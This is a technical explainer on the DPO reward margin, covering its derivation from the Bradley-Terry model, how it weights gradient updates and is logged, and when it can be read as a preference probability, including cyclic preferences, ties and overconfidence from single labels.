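# The DPO reward margin as a measure of preference confidence and of distance from the reference model

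## What the reward margin is and where it comes from

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator (a person or, in most recent datasets, another language model) has marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons with an ordinary classification loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

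The 2023 experiments tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and its use has since spread. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the 2025 models whose developers used DPO or a close variant, though he thinks it can produce a good model but not the best one.

For each pair of responses, the DPO loss depends on a single number, the reward margin. Roughly, the margin is how much more training has raised the model's log-probability for the better response than for the worse one, multiplied by a constant.

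### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The better response of a pair is the chosen response, $y_w$ (for "win"), and the other is the rejected response, $y_l$ (for "lose"). The language model being trained is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The probability that it produces response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives this probability as the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the words and word fragments that the model generates one at a time. Its logarithm is therefore the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

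DPO compares the policy with a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model the policy started from. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the fine-tuned model that generated the responses in the dataset. When no such model is available, as with the dialogue data in their experiments, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that as the reference. A response's log-ratio is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference, $h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, measured in natural-log units called nats. Doubling the response's probability gives a log-ratio of 0.69, halving it gives −0.69, and leaving it unchanged gives zero.

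DPO also needs an assumption about how annotators choose. It takes the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Every response has a score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends on the two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

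Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1.10 gives 75%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The difference is the natural log of the odds. For example, 75% means odds of three to one, and the log of 3 is about 1.10. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the preferences among them unchanged. The derivation of DPO relies on this fact.

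### From the reward to the margin

The derivation starts from the objective that RLHF already used, which is to find the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The penalty is the reverse KL divergence, the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and reference agree and positive otherwise, and the coefficient β sets its weight.

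This problem has an exact solution on paper. Since the KL term is itself an average over the policy's responses, both terms fit under one average. Dividing by −β then turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x), \qquad q(y \mid x) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This average would be another KL divergence, this time from the policy to $q$, except that $q$ is not a probability distribution: its values do not add up to one over all responses. Dividing them by their sum repairs that. The sum is the partition function,

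$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and the quantity to minimize becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, averaged over prompts, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, so it is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which we get by multiplying the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

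As a recipe this is nearly useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $h^*(x,y)$ is the response's log-ratio under the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The troublesome term $Z(x)$ is still there, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. Subtract the reward of one response from that of another and it cancels. The Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference, so

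$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\, h^*(x,y_1) - \beta\, h^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

The reward has disappeared from the right-hand side, where the log-ratios involve only a policy and a reference. What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ stands and to fit it by maximum likelihood, that is, to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The expression inside the logistic function, with the chosen response first, is the reward margin:

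$$m = \beta\, \big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

averaged over the pairs in the dataset. This is the logistic loss that developers already used for training separate reward models, with the policy's own scaled log-ratios in place of the reward model's scores. The substitution deserves some care, though. The preference formula is exact for $\pi^*$, while for a policy in the middle of training it is only a model that the optimizer is still fitting, and $\sigma(m)$ matches real preference frequencies only under further conditions.

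The implicit reward of a response is $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and the margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability, each reward function has exactly one counterpart that equals β times a log-ratio and differs from it only by a term that depends on the prompt. The counterpart is the version for which $Z(x) = 1$. Because the prompt term is discarded, the level of an implicit reward carries no information about the original reward. The term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the difference in their original rewards is preserved, but a difference between responses to two different prompts also includes the discarded terms.

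### A worked example

Suppose that for some prompt the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.2 each, and all other responses together, labelled C, the remaining 0.6. An annotator chose A over B. After training with β = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.36 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.60 for C.

| Response | Reference | After training | Log-ratio | Implicit reward (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
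| A (chosen) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.588 | 0.294 |
| B (rejected) | 0.20 | 0.04 | −1.609 | −0.805 |
| C (all others) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The log-ratio difference between A and B is 0.588 + 1.609 = 2.197. Multiplying by 0.5 gives a reward margin of 1.10, and the logistic function of 1.10 is 0.75. This is the implied preference probability, which means annotators would prefer A to B 75% of the time if the implicit rewards are right.

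The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The reference gave A and B equal probability, and the trained policy makes A nine times as likely as B. With β = 0.5, raising 9 to the power β gives preference odds of three to one, or 75%. The policy's own probability of writing A rather than B is higher, at 90% when those are the only two options. With β = 0.1, the same policy would have a margin of 0.22 and an implied preference probability of only 55%. To reach 75% at that β, training would have to multiply the odds of A against B by 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049. Both values of β are realistic, since Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts.

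The table also shows how $Z(x)$ cancels. The trained policy is optimal for rewards of 0.294, −0.805 and 0, with $Z(x) = 1$. Adding one point to all three rewards multiplies every factor $e^{r/\beta}$ by $e^2$, about 7.4. $Z(x)$ grows by the same factor, so the optimal policy and the margin do not change.

Papers disagree about which of these numbers to call the margin. *LSC-DPO* (2026) calls the log-ratio difference, 2.197 in the example, the "preference margin" and calls 1.10 the scaled margin. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO margin already includes β. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses separate symbols for the log-ratio, the difference and the β-scaled gap, which is the safest practice. Because definitions vary, a margin of 2 in one paper may be ten times as large as a margin of 2 in another. The reward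 margin proper is the β-scaled difference, which goes into the logistic function.

### How the margin controls the size of an update

During training, an optimizer repeatedly changes the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. For DPO that direction comes from the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

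for a single pair. The bracket is the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the gradient weight, and it decides how hard the pair pulls. The derivation is short: the slope of $-\log \sigma(m)$ is $-(1 - \sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$, and the slope of $m$ itself supplies β and the bracket. (The appendix of the 2023 paper prints the chosen and rejected terms inside the weight the wrong way round. Its main text has them right, as does the line-by-line derivation by Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.)

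| Reward margin | Implied preference probability | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.10 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The weight is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the opposite label, or one minus the implied preference probability. If the implicit rewards rank a pair in the wrong order, its weight is above one half. In the example, the weight for the pair of A and B falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.25 once its margin is 1.10, so the same bracket produces an update half as large. At a margin of 3, the weight is about a tenth of its starting value. Training on a pair therefore slows as its margin grows but doesn't stop, since the weight is above zero at every finite margin. Meanwhile, pairs with small or negative margins account for more of the updates.

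Rafailov and colleagues found the weighting important in practice, because a naive version without it could make the language model degenerate. The reference model enters the gradient only through this weighting. Its log-probabilities are constants and drop out of the bracket, so during training the reference only shifts the margin at which each pair's weight begins to fade.

### What training software logs

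The policy's log-probabilities for both responses are already at hand when the program computes the loss, and so are the reference's, so training software can report the rewards at no extra cost. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, defines four such statistics, each an average over the pairs since the last report:

- the chosen reward, which is the implicit reward of the chosen response
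- the rejected reward, the same quantity for the rejected response
- the margin, the first minus the second
- the accuracy, which is the share of pairs whose chosen reward is strictly higher than the rejected reward.

Unless the user supplies another reference, the software uses the policy's initial state as the reference model. Every log-ratio is therefore zero at the first step, as are both rewards and the margin. Accuracy also starts at zero, rather than the 50% expected from guessing, because every pair is a tie and the definition of accuracy doesn't count ties as successes. The loss starts at 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

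Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*, which documents a different training library, prints the log of a run at step 50, about 8% of the way through. The loss has dropped only to 0.684, and accuracy is 57%, or 145 of 255 pairs. The average chosen reward is 0.054 and the average rejected reward is 0.032, a difference of 0.021, but the logged margin is 0.0021. The code probably multiplied by β a second time, since the guide's example command sets β to 0.1. The loss supports this explanation because an average logistic loss can never be lower than the loss at the average margin. At a margin of 0.0021, that minimum would be 0.692, which is higher than the logged loss of 0.684. Logged margins therefore need the same check for β as published ones.

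The derivation of DPO suggests two readings of the reward margin. The margin can be read as a measure of confidence, because applying the logistic function to it gives the model's probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response. It can also be read as a measure of how far training has moved the policy from its reference model. The derivation does not support the claim, made in an older edition of the Hugging Face documentation, that a rising margin indicates a model that is improving and writing better responses.

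## When the margin equals the probability of a preference

Anyone with two language models and a value of β can compute a reward margin, even if neither model was trained on human preferences. For example, if a model has been fine-tuned on cookery books, we can use the original model as the reference and compute an implied preference probability for any two responses. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines an implicit reward for any policy that produces only responses the reference could also produce.

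*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) includes a proof that each such policy is the exact optimum of the RLHF objective for its own implicit reward. This is true by construction, since we calculate the reward from the policy, and it doesn't mean that the policy maximizes any outside reward. The cookery model doesn't come with a β, so we have to choose one, and the percentage depends heavily on our choice. To treat the percentage as a fact about annotators, we need an argument that connects it to their choices.

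### Why the best margin is the log-odds

Start with a single pair. Suppose a share η of annotators would choose response A over response B, and let $m$ be the margin of A over B. The annotators who choose A contribute a loss of $-\log\sigma(m)$ each, and those who choose B contribute $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The average loss and its slope are

$$\varphi(m) = -\eta\log\sigma(m) - (1-\eta)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \varphi'(m) = \sigma(m) - \eta$$

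The slope is negative when $\sigma(m)$ is below η and positive when it is above η. The loss is therefore lowest where $\sigma(m) = \eta$, or $m = \log\big(\eta/(1-\eta)\big)$, the log-odds of the preference. If 75% of annotators choose A, the margin that minimizes the loss is 1.10.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) give the general result in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. A function minimizes the logistic loss over the whole population of prompts, pairs and annotators if and only if it equals the preference log-odds on essentially every pair.

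That result allows the function to assign any number to any pair. DPO margins have less freedom, and real datasets are finite. The margin equals the true log-odds if three further premises hold:

1. Annotators' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that some set of rewards reproduces all the preference probabilities.
2. Some setting of the policy's parameters gives implicit rewards that match those rewards, up to a constant for each prompt.
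3. The data contain enough labels, on the relevant pairs, to determine the log-odds, and the optimizer finds the minimum.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the model being trained is expressive enough, it can reach the lowest loss that any function could reach.

Training stops short of the exact minimum, so it helps to know what a near miss costs. Wills and colleagues measure the cost in contextual preference accuracy, the rate at which the sign of the margin agrees with an annotator's choice, with half credit when the margin is zero. Even a perfect predictor scores below 100% where annotators disagree. If 75% of them choose A, the best possible accuracy on that pair is 75%. For a margin function $f$ with accuracy $P(f)$ and average loss $\mathcal{L}(f)$, they show that

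$$P^* - P(f) \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(f) - \mathcal{L}^*}$$

where $P^*$ is the best possible accuracy and $\mathcal{L}^*$ the lowest possible loss. An excess loss of 0.01 guarantees an accuracy within 14 percentage points of the best. To guarantee 1.4 points, the excess has to fall to 0.0001.

An intermediate step in the proof bounds the error in the implied preference probability. On each pair, the excess loss is the KL divergence between the true and implied probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality limits how far apart two probabilities with a given divergence can be. If the excess loss is 0.01, the average error in the implied probability is therefore at most about 7 percentage points. For reading the margin as a probability, this bound matters more than a guarantee about accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the margin's sign.

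In practice $\mathcal{L}^*$ is unknown, because it depends on how much annotators disagree. If they split 75 to 25 on every pair, the lowest possible loss is 0.562, and if they always agree, it is zero. A loss of 0.57 is therefore close to perfect in the first case and poor in the second, and we can't determine which case we are in from the training curve alone.

### Preferences that no rewards can fit

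A margin is the difference between two implicit rewards, so the margins around any three responses have to cancel:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

The log-odds of real preferences don't have to satisfy this constraint. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Each log-odds is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and the three add up to 2.54. No set of margins can match them, because margins around a cycle must add up to zero. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when every margin is zero. DPO then implies a 50% preference on each pair, even though 70% of annotators prefer the same response.

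Such cycles can arise when different attributes decide different comparisons, as the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains. A might beat B on accuracy, B might beat C on clarity, and C might beat A on brevity. Pooling annotators' preferences can also produce a cycle, even when each annotator is consistent. If a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

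Bradley-Terry can also fail when the preferences contain no cycle. The table shows three sets of preferences and the best fit that DPO could reach for each from equal numbers of comparisons.

| Preferences | A over B | B over C | A over C | Log-odds around the triangle | Best-fitting probabilities, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70% | 70% | 84% | 0 | 70%, 70%, 84% |
| Consistent order, equal majorities | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.85 | 64%, 64%, 76% |
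| Cycle | 70% | 70% | 30% | 2.54 | 50%, 50%, 50% |

In the middle row, the majority ranks A above B and B above C without contradiction. But odds multiply under Bradley-Terry, so odds of 7 to 3 for each step imply odds of 49 to 9 for A over C, a probability of 84%. Annotators who are no surer about A over C than about the smaller steps violate this rule, and the best fit gets all three probabilities wrong.

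Wills and colleagues measure how badly Bradley-Terry fails with a quantity they call triangle-curl. They draw three responses to a prompt at random, add up the log-odds around the triangle, square the sum, and average over many such draws and prompts. Squaring stops positive and negative sums from cancelling. If no preference is completely certain, triangle-curl is zero exactly when the preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

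For a model that can express any rewards, the lowest achievable excess loss is at most triangle-curl divided by 24. In the cyclic example, suppose A, B and C are equally likely and the draws may repeat a response. Triangle-curl is then 1.44, so the bound is 0.060, while the actual excess is 0.055. If the true and implied probabilities both stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1, triangle-curl also gives a lower bound, so any nonzero triangle-curl leaves an excess loss that increasing the model's size cannot remove.

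Wills and colleagues leave methods for estimating triangle-curl to future work. Their theory therefore quantifies the harm from a given violation of Bradley-Terry, but not how much harm DPO incurs on real preference datasets. One alternative is to model the cycles directly. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits the log-odds into a part from a consistent ranking and a cyclic part, and fits both, whereas a DPO margin can represent only the ranking part.

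Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when preferences don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, training finds the closest model that does. The closest model has the smallest average KL divergence between true and implied preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. In the cyclic example, suppose the dataset contains many comparisons of A with B and of B with C, but hardly any of C with A. Training then puts the margins of A over B and of B over C near 0.85 each. The margin of A over C has to be their sum, 1.69, which implies an 84% probability that A is preferred to C, although only 30% of annotators prefer it.

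Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way to guarantee that comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model, which is to take the chosen responses from one source and the rejected ones independently from another. The reward for a response is then the log of how many times more likely the first source is to write it than the second. Developers come close to this when they take every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected response from a weak one. No annotator compares the responses in that case, so the implied probability, even if it is accurate, is the probability that the strong model wrote this response and the weak model wrote the other.

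### Policies that cannot express the rewards

Even when preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the policy may be unable to represent the rewards behind them. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a small example. There are three possible responses, which we can call best, middle and worst, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable parameter θ:

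$$\pi_\theta(\text{best}) = \frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi_\theta(\text{middle}) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi_\theta(\text{worst}) = \frac{1}{Z}, \qquad Z = 1 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}$$

The reference has θ = 0, so each response starts with a probability of one third. The margin of middle over worst is βθ, and the margin of best over worst is −βθ. Both margins should be positive, but they can't both be, because one is the negative of the other. Training therefore gets at least one of them wrong, and which one depends on the pairs in the dataset.

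| Pair | True preference probability | Implied, mostly middle against worst | Implied, mostly best against middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best over middle | 73% | 12% | 73% |
| Middle over worst | 73% | 73% | 38% |
| Best over worst | 88% | 27% | 62% |

When most comparisons are between middle and worst, DPO matches the 73% preference on that pair by setting βθ to 1. This makes the margin of best over middle −2, which reverses the annotators' preference. With β = 1, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, and the policy's average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. This happens even though Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons from a true Bradley-Terry model and exact minimization of the loss. If most comparisons are instead between best and middle, DPO ranks the best response first but the middle one below the worst.

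A language model has billions of parameters rather than one, so the conflict will be less stark. Gopalan and colleagues argue that it persists because the possible combinations of prompt and response still far outnumber the parameters. Their proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to each training response's implicit reward so that the policy doesn't have to account for every mismatch. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The model scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The larger gain from AuxDPO is consistent with misspecification hurting real models, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment measured exam answers, not errors in the implied probabilities, and the offsets might help for other reasons.

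Wills and colleagues show that, for sufficiently smooth rewards, enlarging the scoring network can make the error from its limited capacity as small as desired, but doesn't change the triangle-curl term, which comes from cyclic preferences.

### Pairs that nobody compared

Even when the first two premises hold, Pukdee and colleagues prove exact recovery only for pairs that the data compare. Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never across the two pairs. Adding five points to the rewards of both C and D changes none of the observed preference probabilities, so the loss does not constrain the margin of A over C.

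*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* notes that preference datasets often contain a single comparison for each prompt. The margin between any other two responses to that prompt depends on what the policy has generalized from other data. For the labelled pair, a single choice looks the same as unanimous agreement, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit.

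### Three meanings of confidence

If all the premises hold and a pair has a margin of 0.85, we might naturally say that the model is 70% confident that A is better than B, although "confident" could mean several things.

One is agreement, the share of annotators who would choose A. This is the quantity in the derivation, and the only one of the three that the margin estimates.

The ideal margin doesn't measure the strength of a preference, or how much better people think A is. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, and 99% of people choose the clean version, the ideal margin is 4.60, although hardly any of them would care much which answer they got. If two answers about a medical treatment split people 60 to 40, with strong feelings on both sides, the ideal margin is only 0.41. The DPO loss uses only the direction of each choice, even in datasets where annotators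 also recorded its strength.

The last sense of confidence is certainty about the estimate itself, which the margin doesn't measure because it is a point estimate without an error bar. The estimated log-odds are 0.85 whether 7 out of 10 annotators chose A or 700 out of 1,000 did. But in the small sample the true share could easily be 25 points higher or lower, while in the large one the uncertainty is about 3 points.

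Agreement and strength are related, but only through the noise in people's judgments. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* models an annotator's impression of a response as its reward plus random noise, with a noise scale $q(x)$ that can differ between prompts. The probability of choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

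A reward gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 gives a preference probability of 73%, and so does a gap of 4 with a noise scale of 4. We can estimate only the ratio of the gap to the noise scale from binary choices, however many we collect. Ordinary DPO fixes the noise scale at 1 for every prompt, so it measures rewards in units of annotator noise. A larger margin on one prompt than on another could therefore reflect a bigger difference in quality or a question that people find easier to judge. The paper's method instead learns a relative noise scale for each prompt.

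The noise also affects the policy that DPO produces. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) points out that doubling every reward while keeping β fixed has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Suppose careful and hurried annotators see the same reward gap of 2, but the careful ones have a noise scale of 1 and the hurried ones a scale of 4. The ideal margins are then 2 and 0.5. At β = 0.1, these correspond to log-ratio differences of 20 and 5 nats, so training on the hurried annotators' data should move the policy much less from the reference, even though the reward gap is the same.

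A 70% preference for A could mean that every annotator would choose A 70% of the time, or that 70% of annotators would always choose A and the rest would always choose B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result that pairwise choices can't identify the mix of annotator types, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. The distinction matters because *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces much of the disagreement between annotators to differences in perspective rather than noise. It also finds that standard reward models strongly favour one response on pairs that divide annotators. Those were separate reward models, but Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's loss from the same Bradley-Terry setup.

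### What a margin near zero can mean

A margin near zero is the hardest to interpret because it has three possible explanations. People may see no difference between the responses, they may be split evenly with strong preferences on each side, or training may not have affected the pair's margin. Margins usually start at zero, even for pairs on which all annotators would agree. Telling these cases apart requires other information, such as repeated annotations or a record of the training pairs.

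The Bradley-Terry model can't represent ties, because it requires every comparison to have a winner. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with two older models that can. In the Rao-Kupper model (1967), people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. In the Davidson model (1970), the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning.

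The probability that corresponds to a given margin depends on the preference model. Chen and colleagues set both of their models that allow ties so that evenly matched responses tie half the time. With that setting, a margin of 1.10 under Rao-Kupper means a 50% chance that A wins, a 40% chance of a tie and a 10% chance that B wins. Under Bradley-Terry, the same margin means a 75% chance that A wins and a 25% chance that B wins.

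If we treat a tie as a 50/50 preference, its ideal DPO margin is zero. (The paper's formula for the ideal margin has an extra β in front of the log-odds, which doesn't follow from its own expression for the optimal policy, but a 50/50 pair gives zero either way.) Chen and colleagues tested how close DPO comes to this ideal with a 7-billion-parameter translation model. For each Chinese sentence, they sampled 32 English translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair.

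After ordinary DPO training on clear pairs only, the margins on tied pairs from a separate test set averaged between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on β. This average was close to the ideal of 0 because large positive and negative margins cancelled. The standard deviation was between 7.9 and 13.2. A margin of 8 implies a preference probability of 99.97%, and most tied pairs had implied probabilities close to 0 or 1.

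Adding tied pairs to the training data reduced the standard deviation to between 2.7 and 4.8, but made DPO's translations worse. The Rao-Kupper loss reduced it further, to between 1.3 and 1.7, without making the translations worse. The results come from one fairly old model, and the ties were pairs with nearly equal scores on BLEURT, an automatic metric. Human translators might have had a real preference on some of these pairs, but it is very unlikely that they would have been close to unanimous on most of them.

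## Why training on single labels makes the margin overconfident

Preference datasets usually record one choice for each pair, and DPO has no finite target margin for such a pair. This probably partly explains why the translation model, which was trained on clear pairs with one label each, produced such extreme margins on tied pairs.

### A single label has no best margin

If ten annotators compare responses A and B and seven choose A, the margin that minimizes the loss is the log-odds, ln(7/3) = 0.85. Raising the margin further increases the loss on the three B labels by more than it reduces the loss on the seven A labels. If the dataset contains only one annotator's choice, and that choice is A, the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets.

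| Margin of A over B | Implied preference for A | Average loss, ten labels (7 to 3) | Loss, one label (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.949 | 0.049 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2.400 | 0.0003 |

With one label, the loss falls at every step and approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity. If the label had come from one of the three annotators who chose B, training would push the margin towards minus infinity instead.

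Adding annotators reduces the overconfidence only gradually. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response that 80% of people prefer. With three annotators, there is a 51% chance that all three choose it, in which case the data show no disagreement.

### Why β does not hold the margin back

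β sets the penalty for leaving the reference model, but it does not prevent this overconfidence. RLHF balances that penalty against a reward that is already fixed. DPO learns the reward and the policy together, and the best log-ratio difference for a pair is the log-odds of the preference divided by β. When the preference is unanimous, the log-odds are infinite, so the best difference is infinite whatever the value of β.

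Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed this with three possible responses and one comparison for each pair: *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c*, and *a* beat *c*. They gave the policy one adjustable parameter per response and trained it for 18,000 steps. At every β they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always produced *a*, even though the reference model gave all three responses equal probability.

Training a separate reward model on the same labels also pushes the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' rewards toward infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which makes it underfit the labels. Its rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can still outweigh them. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

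Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, determine when the DPO loss is minimized over a whole dataset. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. For any positive β, the loss then reaches its lower limit exactly when the probability of every rejected response goes to zero while every chosen response keeps some probability above zero, however small.

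For example, suppose β = 0.5 and the reference model is the earlier one, which gives A and B a probability of 0.2 each and all other responses 0.6 in total. A policy that raises A to 0.39998 and cuts B to 0.00002 has a margin of about 5. A second policy that cuts A to 0.001 and B to 0.000000045, and moves nearly all the probability to other responses, also has a margin of about 5. The loss is 0.007 for both, although the second policy almost never produces A, the response the annotator chose.

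Fisch and colleagues argue that their simple assumptions are more realistic than they look, because language models have billions of parameters and most pairs have one label or a few. β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution, but training still moves toward it.

### What stops the margin in practice

Real margins are finite, most obviously because training ends. We can work out how fast a margin grows if a policy trains on a single pair by plain gradient descent, with small steps, and the bracket in the gradient keeps a constant length. The growth rate of the margin is then proportional to the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$, and a margin that starts at zero satisfies

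$$m + e^{m} = 1 + kt$$

where $t$ is training time and $k$ depends on the learning rate, the length of the bracket and β. The margin passes 0.85 when $kt$ is about 2, 3 when it is 22, and 6 when it is 408. The implied probability at those points is 70%, 95% and 99.8%. Annotators' opinions are the same throughout, so the percentage depends only on when the developer stops.

The pairs also share parameters, so an update for one pair changes the margins of others. This is the best argument that single labels might be enough. Suppose a dataset contains 100 nearly identical comparisons, each with one label, and 70 of the labels favour the more detailed answer. A model that can't distinguish the comparisons has to give them all the same margin, and the loss is lowest when that margin is 0.85. Contradictory labels on similar pairs therefore have the same effect as labels from several annotators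 on one pair. Ordinary logistic regression learns sensible probabilities from single labels in this way.

The argument fails to the extent that the model can tell the comparisons apart. A large model can memorize that the label went one way for one prompt and the other way for a similar prompt, and then both margins can grow. How much a model averages over similar comparisons rather than memorizing each one depends on its size, the variety of the data and the number of passes over it. None of these tracks how much annotators disagree, so there is no reason for the margin to stop growing at the right value.

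Stopping training early can also leave the margin too small, since every implied probability starts at 50%. Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs is lowest, rather than after a fixed number of epochs (passes over the data), gives some protection against a margin that is too small or too large, because a confident error on a held-out label raises that loss sharply.

### Wrong labels

Some labels are mistakes rather than real minority opinions. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites work estimating that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, are noisy, though some of that noise may be real disagreement.

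Random labeling errors affect the margin in opposite ways, depending on whether the model pools labels or memorizes them. Suppose 95% of careful annotators prefer A, but errors flip a quarter of all labels. The share of labels for A falls to 72.5%. The best margin for a model that pools then falls from 2.94 to 0.97, which makes the model less confident than careful annotators would be. A model that memorizes becomes nearly certain on every training pair, including those with flipped labels.

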